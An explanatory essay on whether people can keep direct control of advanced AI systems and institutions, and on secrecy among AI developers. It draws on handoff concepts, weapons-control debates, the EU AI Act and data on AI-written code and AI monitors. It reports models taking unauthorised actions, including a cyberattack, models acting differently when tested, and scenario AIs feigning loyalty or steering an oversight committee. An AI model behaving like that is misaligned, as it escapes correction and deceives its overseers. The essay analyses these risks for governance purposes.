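# Keeping Humans in Direct Control of AI and Political Institutions, and the Role of Secrecy in AI Development

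## The two questions and the background they need

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about two questions raised by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is whether people can and should keep making the important decisions themselves. This question applies both to AI systems, which now carry out long stretches of work with nobody directing each step, and to political institutions, where officials may come to rely on such systems to draft laws, sort benefit claims or run a police force. The second is whether AI developers should keep their work secret. Secrecy may stop careless rivals from copying the work and gaining power through it, but it may also hide dangers from people who would have stepped in, and leave a great deal of power with whoever holds the secret.

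Direct human control means that people make the consequential decisions themselves, understand them, and can refuse or reverse them. Signing off is not enough, because people can approve decisions they have not really made. A minister who reads three options, understands them and picks one has direct control, but a minister who approves whatever an AI system recommends, four hundred times a day, does not. This kind of routine approval is only one of several ways of handing decisions over.

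### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. They can write code, translate and work through chemistry problems, whereas a chess program can only play chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this way, and its vocabulary is a fair guide to common usage because more than 100 experts wrote the report.

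A frontier model gets its abilities through training, not from code that engineers write line by line. The model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, and the weights shift accordingly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of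 US dollars.

The money spent on training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it again, so developers have good reason to guard it. Some publish it anyway, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet.

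The file's makers can also look at every number in it and still not know what the model will do. Researchers understand the inner workings of these models poorly, and the models sometimes turn out to have abilities that their developers did not predict.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and to software that lets it plan, take a step, look at the result and plan again. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as a system that pursues goals with little to no human oversight. Agents are so important to the question of control because they work with limited oversight, or none. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, relays a demonstration by the American company Anthropic. According to the company, an engineer made a single request to its model Claude Fable 5.2 for a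 prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the agents did the writing, testing and reviewing. The resulting system boots on a laptop.

AI agents cannot yet replace staff on every kind of task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

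Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits that people meant it to have. Researchers also use the word for the work of achieving this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. But a system can behave as intended while pursuing other goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants but leaves it largely unknown why the system does it. Many different goals would produce the same good conduct in training and different conduct in new situations. Frontier systems can also frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as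 a result.

### Who builds the strongest systems

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models on the market in late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists their newest releases as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in between. None of the four models is open-weight.

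The ranking of the top models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but rates it poor at software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 take the top two places on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

An AI company may not sell all of its models to the public. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse, is available to any paying customer, while Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organisations that the company has vetted. Anthropic keeps other models entirely in-house. Researchers call a developer's own use of a model internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed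 an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, then its best released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell.

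By November the gap looked wider, although the evidence is of a different kind. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises their view that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, but Axios also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays the same reporting, describes employees debating whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

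### The control problem and the political problem

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two problems that must be solved for extremely advanced AI to turn out well: the control problem and the political problem.

- The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend.
- The political problem is how to bring it about that the people and institutions whom such AI empowers use it for the common good.

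Either problem can be solved while the other is not. Suppose a dictator owns an AI that does exactly what he tells it and never oversteps a limit he has set. He orders it to read the country's private messages, list his opponents and direct the police to their homes, and it does so without mistakes. The AI is under control, but the political problem is about as bad as it can be, and making the AI more reliable would only help the dictator.

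Suppose an honest, popular elected government wants to shorten hospital waiting lists and tells an AI system to do so. The quickest way to shorten a list is to remove people from it, so the system strikes off every patient who misses a single phone call. The government had good aims, but the system did not carry them out. Rendall and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the sorcerer's apprentice. They add that, unlike in the fable, a system might recognise what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it.

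Control failures have already happened on a small scale. In 2026, models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took actions in the outside world that nobody had authorized, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported a warning by Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, that cited such incidents. Marks said that nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably, and that the field instead has "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

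The word "alignment" does not by itself separate Bostrom's two problems, because it leaves open whose intentions the AI follows. Bengio and colleagues note that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The dictator's AI is perfectly aligned with the dictator. A company's report that its model is well aligned therefore raises the question of whose intentions it is aligned with.

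### Races, and why safety takes time

Developers are in a race when each gains a great deal by being first and loses a great deal by being late. They may be competing for customers, military advantage or, in the scenarios that most worry Bostrom, a lasting say over the future. Races are dangerous because safety work can take time that racing developers don't have.

Bostrom points out that some control measures may be impossible to build until the rest of an AI system is finished, because they depend on its details. If designing, installing and testing them takes six months, a developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival can do this work and still finish first. But if a developer only two months ahead stops to do it, the rival will have a finished system four months before the safe one is ready. If the rival skips the safety work, the world's first such system will be unsafe. With enough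 competitors close behind, Bostrom expects at least one to be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Safety measures can also reduce a system's performance. In another of Bostrom's examples, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer who insists on the safe version may then lose the lead even without pausing. Researchers call the general pattern a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes everyone to cut precautions.

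Companies have already accepted smaller setbacks of this sort. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen its security. Both companies were still releasing leading models in November, but the delays show that the trade-off is real. An analyst made the racing argument to Axios in August, saying that if the other companies slow down and Anthropic does not, Anthropic probably gets to human-level AI first.

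This kind of pressure can arise even if no one is reckless. According to Fortune, Marks said that companies keep building partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors. Competing companies can all reason this way about one another. Restraint by one firm may also change little. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats the episode as typical of the competition.

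It is less clear whether countries are also racing. American politicians and executives often speak of a race with China, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They do not see the level of secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also warn that talk of a race could start one.

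### What overseers can know

Nobody can control a system without information about it. A parliament has to know that a model exists before it can restrict it, and an inspector cannot judge test results that a company keeps private. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a published risk report. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those deployed internally. They accept that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

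Developers' own knowledge has limits too. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities. An overseer who sees everything the company sees would still face that uncertainty, and one who sees less would face more.

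How much a developer needs to disclose depends on what the overseer needs to know. Bostrom observes that openness about what AI systems can do would help a government see when and where to intervene, and a company can provide this information without publishing its code. Racing discourages even this limited disclosure, since Rendall and colleagues expect it to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. But information that reaches overseers can also reach rivals. If a careful developer publishes how its model works, a competitor willing to skip the six months of control work can build the same thing sooner. Yet voters and officials with formal authority over the technology have only the developer's word for what it is doing if it publishes nothing.

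## What counts as direct human control

Information is only part of control, because an official can read every report on an AI system and still have no effect on what it does.

Suppose a town council uses an AI system to help with its yearly budget. The council keeps direct control if the system only does the sums and looks up what last year's road repairs cost, while the councillors debate among themselves whether the library matters more than the swimming pool.

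The council could also let the system write the whole budget and then vote on it. How much control this leaves depends on how carefully councillors review the draft. Councillors who go through it and send half of it back are still close to deciding for themselves, unlike those who vote yes just to end the meeting. The council would have less control if the system could spend as it saw fit unless the council blocked a payment within a week, because any payment nobody checked would go through. The council could also set only the goals, such as flat taxes and decent roads, and leave the rest to the system, which could then close the library without breaking either instruction. Or it could keep only its legal authority, signing each budget while the system decided the spending.

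Having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part at some step, is not enough for direct human control, though people often cite it to defend such arrangements. A council could meet this definition by signing every document without reading any of them.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes decision-handoff from trust-handoff. Decision-handoff means letting AI systems make decisions on their own, including when people are nominally in charge but accept whatever the systems recommend. Trust-handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to, and relying on them not to.

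The small examples come from Kokotajlo's own programming. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, writes most of his code. He made a small trust-handoff by relying on Claude not to plant security holes in it, which Anthropic's tests indicate Claude could do without his noticing. He then made a small decision-handoff when he stopped choosing things like file structures himself. He now gives Claude a general goal and accepts what it suggests, unless the suggestion is "so obviously insane that I can tell in two seconds".

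AI 2027 describes a large trust-handoff and a large decision-handoff. In September 2027 of the scenario, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 run across a fictional company's data centres. Agent-4 has helped build the company's network security, advises its leadership, and is now designing its own successor. It seems loyal, but if it isn't, it may end up controlling the whole world. This is the trust-handoff, although people still give the orders. The decision-handoff comes in July 2028, when another system, Safer-4, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect. Safer-4 is instructed to obey a human oversight committee, and the committee raises no objection.

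Trust-handoff can happen long before decision-handoff. In the ending of AI 2027 where the AIs take over, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders for months after the AIs become able to seize power. The AIs obey because they are pretending to be loyal. Kokotajlo can imagine the reverse, where AIs make all the important decisions but are monitored so closely that a takeover would fail, but he finds it hard to picture in practice.

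The reasons for handing over trust and for handing over decisions also differ. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie, scheme to get rivals off the board, and prove impossible to fire. Another would do none of this and would always obey the board, but has different values and a greater taste for risk. The board could safely give the second candidate the bank password, but letting that person set the organisation's direction could still be a mistake. To extend the example the other way, a board might let a brilliant but dishonest candidate set its strategy, as long as two other people had to sign every payment.

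One reader told Kokotajlo that the distinction seemed practically meaningless. He answered that it helps counter a common reply. When someone objects that a company plans to hand over to AI as soon as possible, its defenders can say that people will still make all the important decisions. That may be true, but it only addresses the worry about decision-handoff, not the fear of what the systems could do if they stopped obeying.

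### Meaningful human control of weapons

Governments have argued about a version of this question for more than a decade because of weapons that choose their own targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

Two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, defined "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from this debate, by two conditions that *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls tracking and tracing. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains this to mean that the system would behave differently if the reasons were different. Suppose a commander sends a weapon after a tank, and the tank parks beside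 a school. The commander now has a strong reason to hold fire. The weapon tracks that reason if it holds fire beside the school but would shoot the tank on open ground. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in the right position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to make the decision. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an archer who senses the wind changing and waits for a lull before shooting. The archer controls that shot. An arrow that could steer itself back to its programmed path would follow the archer's intent, and so might still satisfy the tracking condition, but no human would be controlling it. Meaningful human control therefore allows people to hand over many decisions, while direct human control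 does not.

Diplomats have mostly relied on limits that people set in advance. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should keep a responsible chain of command and restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission and that people can deactivate it in time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had asked whether this wording accepts that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The measures strongly suggest that it does. For example, a commander who sends a weapon into one valley for one hour to destroy tanks decides the area, duration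 and type of target, but not which tank the weapon attacks.

The expert group's final report, agreed in September 2026, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had argued that requirements for testing and for predictable, reliable targeting are essential to making human control meaningful. The commander's limits on place and time are much less useful if nobody can predict what the weapon will do within them.

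States also disagree about how much control is enough. At the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. United States policy has avoided the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports, "control" might imply constant human input. Austria holds that humans must always remain in control. In November the states agreed to keep working on an instrument until 2028, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that they left open whether it will be binding.

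### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The law's text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 14* includes a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system safely.

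These are all abilities that nobody has to use. A benefits clerk who could override the system but hasn't done so for three years may satisfy every item. The law addresses this problem by mentioning automation bias, but that is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Telling the clerk about automation bias won't help much if the office allows only forty seconds per claim. The duty isn't in force yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the EU moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products.

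AI agents raise a further problem because the usual models of oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can step in. Baum and colleagues imagine the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would take up the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she checked only overall patterns, she might discover too late that it had leaked unpublished results to a journalist. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, then inspect its logs and revise the instructions. She has to spell these out because the agent lacks the years in the group from which a human secretary would learn much of this.

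Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is in line with Article 14. Such oversight gives the research leader more control than she would have if she only set goals, since some decisions come back to her. But she has direct control only over those decisions, and only if she foresaw which ones would come back.

### The committee that always agrees

The committee that oversees Safer-4 could have blocked the treaty. Its members had objected to earlier proposals, but each time Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. By the time of the treaty, they thought objecting would only waste time.

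If control means legal authority or a veto, the committee has it. It probably also has most of what Article 14 lists, since it can reject any proposal, though it is doubtful that its members understand the limits of a system far more capable than they are. Kokotajlo still counts the case as a decision-handoff, and compares it to a child king who leaves the kingdom to a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the Vizier's mind. The committee also lacks direct human control, because its members didn't make the treaty and know only the reasons for it that Safer-4 gave them.

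It is less clear whether Safer-4 is under meaningful human control. Tracking requires that the system would act differently if people's reasons were different. Safer-4's actions match the committee's reasons every time, but this is because the members change their minds, not because Safer-4 changes its actions. On a broader reading, Safer-4 might still track the members' long-term plans and values, which Baum and colleagues call distal reasons. Perhaps the members want peace above all, and the treaty secures it. Even so, the tracing condition requires a person who understands what Safer-4 can do, and there may be no such person.

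The committee members changed their minds after hearing reasons, which doesn't by itself mean they lost control. A patient who objects to an operation, hears the surgeon's reasons and agrees is still in control of the treatment. But the patient can ask another surgeon, whereas the committee has nobody of Safer-4's ability to consult, so it can't easily tell a correct argument from one that is only persuasive. An independent adviser of similar ability would help the committee much more than a stronger legal veto.

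### Objections, and some practical tests

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, Onni, called both kinds of handoff slippery and, in a loose sense, unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo himself says that they are matters of degree. Trust-handoff ranges from a single AI that runs a security system and could cover its tracks to AI models from different companies that watch one another, where disaster follows only if they all collude. Kokotajlo also suggests that people might avoid trust-handoff through some scheme in which AIs watch one another, and Onni asked whether such a scheme would itself count as trust-handoff. Without a clear line between the two, nobody can show that a prediction of trust-handoff by a certain date was wrong. Kokotajlo did not accept that the notions are unfalsifiable, but agreed that they should be easier to measure.

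Onni also pointed out that people already depend on one another in this way. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them, but it seems odd to say that the owners have handed over trust. This shows that dependence alone is not a loss of control. But employees have different interests, and any of them can warn the owners, while a thousand copies of one model may have the same hidden goal. Onni suggested asking how good the checks are and how much power sits with one AI instead of several competing ones, which is easier to observe than trust.

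In another reply, a commenter described a president who makes every decision alone, but on the basis of briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The commenter called this an "epistemic handoff" and thought it looked like decision-handoff in disguise. Presidents have always relied on briefings, so what matters is whether anyone else can produce a competing one.

The definitions are still useful despite these objections, but someone has to say what to look for. Direct human control requires people to make the decision themselves, so one test is who generates the options. A minister who chooses among three policies has less control than it seems if one system wrote all three and nobody could have added a fourth. The president's briefings show that it also matters who supplies the facts.

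People must also be able to refuse, so an inspector can check whether they ever veto anything. A record with no vetoes is a warning sign but proves little, because people seldom turn down an assistant who knows what they want. The inspector could learn more by slipping in a few deliberately wrong proposals to see whether people reject them. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

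People must understand what they decide. If they could do the work unaided, even if more slowly and less well, that is good evidence that they do. This test is too strict where people can check an answer they could not have found, as with many mathematical proofs. Finally, they must be able to undo the arrangement. The legal right to switch a system off is of little use once everyone who used to do the job has left. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place during a handoff, in case the AIs hand decisions back.

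### Five cases

A programmer who accepts almost all the code Claude writes has given up direct control over how the program works. He can still take control back by writing the code himself or returning to an earlier version he saved, at least until he forgets how the program works or other people come to depend on it.

In a driverless car, the passenger chooses where to go and the car makes every decision on the road. The passenger does not directly control the driving, but the car may still be under meaningful human control. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) describes the tracking condition as satisfied when the car's behaviour fits the driver's reasons at every level, from wanting to go home to wanting a smooth lane change. Baum and colleagues point out that a car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to track the driver's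 wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Most passengers would happily let the car drive. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported automating tasks like driving but rejected the idea that machines should govern people. That distinction is reasonable for one car, but if a single model drove every car in a country, people would be placing enormous trust in it, even if each passenger still chose the destination.

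Kokotajlo's hospital hands over many decisions about patient care because the evidence indicates that an AI system is more competent than the doctors and nurses. This is also a trust-handoff, since the system could easily kill patients. Giving a doctor an override button that nobody presses may satisfy the EU's list, but the hospital would learn more by running a ward without the system for a day every few months, which would show whether the staff can still do the work and whether the hospital can undo the arrangement. The drawback is that patients will get worse care on those days if the system really is better.

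A nuclear launch order is different because nobody can reverse it. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and an AI system judges whether the warning is real. Only the president can order a launch, so formally there has been no decision-handoff. But a false warning could cause a war, and the president, with no time to investigate, must rely on the system's judgment. This is a trust-handoff, because the system could do grave harm even though it cannot fire a missile. A separate warning system that the AI cannot affect would strengthen human control more than requiring a second signature on the order.

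An elected parliament that passes AI-drafted bills keeps its full legal authority. A better test of its control than counting the bills it defeats is whether the bills change after an election. Governments with firm majorities seldom lose votes even when people write every word, and ministers often drop bills their own members won't support. If a new majority with different promises gets nearly the same bills from the system, the members are in the position of Kokotajlo's child king. If the bills change with the majority, the members at least set the goals. To have direct control, they would also need to write serious amendments of their own and employ people who can work out what a bill does without asking the system that drafted it.

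## Can people keep control of AI systems more capable than they are?

A parliament can write serious amendments to an AI-drafted bill only if its members can follow what the system drafted. Many researchers expect people to lose this ability as AI systems overtake them, and expect control to slip away even if nobody decides to give it up. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will work too fast, and produce work too complex, for people to review it.
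2. Organisations that keep people making the decisions will lose to organisations that do not.
3. Using AI to check AI moves the need for trust without removing it.

The argument depends on all three premises. If only the first were true, people could slow the systems down to a pace they could follow, but under the second, anyone who does so falls behind. People could keep the speed and have another AI system inspect the work, but under the third, they would have to trust that system. If all three premises hold, people can only approve work that nobody has judged.

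*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes a chief executive whose competitors use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The executive buys an AGI system too, and it carries out orders and gives advice that is always good. Aguirre asks when the executive's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". This could happen even if the system is perfectly aligned.

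*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same process across a whole economy. AI systems begin with emails and paperwork, move on to running departments, and end up managing supply chains too complex for any person. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible at the time. By the end, people have lost the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. Armies cannot give them up either, because an army without AI would be outmatched.

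*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the idea of control "slipping" a little more exact by defining a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Nobody has a scale that measures both, so the formula can't produce a forecast, but it helps distinguish a widening gap from a loss of control. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, but the safeguards may have had room to spare, and even a constant gap may already be dangerous. The paper adds that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people who keep their decision rights, could replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. The three premises therefore have to show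 that people will lose these things, not only that AI will do more of the work.

### How much of their own work AI companies delegate

AI companies are a useful test case because they delegate more work to AI than almost anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The Decoder has reported a share above 90%.

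Writing code is only part of AI research, and in September Anthropic published a wider set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. However, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise the work without understanding the result.

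OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents are far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company cautions that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

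People still supply most of the ideas in AI research, though a smaller share than before. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

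### Reviewing the work

The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reads before it goes into the product. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

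The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, and the share of pull requests on which they left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment.

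This is what the first premise predicts. But the code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, whereas it would rise if reviewers were letting more faults through. Developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Such measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI and had no cap on its AI budget.

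The finding partly supports both sides. People stopped reviewing about a fifth of the changes and the product kept working, so AI reviewers may be adequate for this kind of code. Developers could also still undo changes they had approved. But direct human control requires people to understand the software, and a company's software can work even if none of its staff could explain it.

There are signs of this inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and says that staff increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people write fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grows. Reviewers can use AI to help them understand a change, and 79% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review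 Practices* (2026) did so, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of code.

Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to review its work. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. More encouragingly, in an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's output more and deferred to it less.

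A person can improve on a capable system's answers only if they can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer who overrules ten of its answers without knowing which five are wrong will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones, and the two together will do worse than the system alone. A reviewer who corrects three of the five mistakes and changes nothing else will improve the results.

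For now, OpenAI's researchers seem more like the second reviewer. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September predecessor of the November report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Supervisors still matter because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

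An experiment at Anthropic suggests that this advantage is shrinking. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These percentages do not show that Claude has better judgment than its users, because Anthropic chose moments where people had gone wrong and a Claude model did the judging. The increase is more informative. If it continues and extends to decisions that people usually get right, overruling the system will help less and less often.

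The first premise treats volume and complexity as one problem, but they need different remedies. Bodkin and colleagues think volume will overwhelm reviewers long before AI output becomes too complex for experts to understand. A company can deal with volume by sampling, as in the comprehension audit they propose. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and the people responsible must explain it without AI help. They must know its design and behaviour thoroughly, but need not explain the inner workings of a neural network, which nobody can. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it, and a unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything. Such audits would do little about work that no expert could understand even with a month to study it.

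### What competition does to careful organisations

Competition pushes people out of decisions. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace by "routing work around human review" instead of reviewing faster. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development once Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened at the company. Competition gives companies a strong reason to remove that bottleneck.

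The second premise, that organisations which resist will lose, goes further than the study shows. AI raised pull request output by 44% in the company's newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. He and his colleagues also stress that pull requests measure activity, not the value of the work. A competitor with an old, stable product might lose little by having people read every change.

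The premise also depends on the law. An airline that puts two pilots in the cockpit does not lose to one that flies with none, because regulators would ground the second airline. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of taking humans out of decisions, so the premise is strongest between countries, where no regulator has authority over the rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. For comparison, they recall that before the first atomic test some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

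### Using AI to check AI

Anthropic already relies heavily on AI to oversee AI. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one action in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Those reviewers have to trust that the software picked the right cases.

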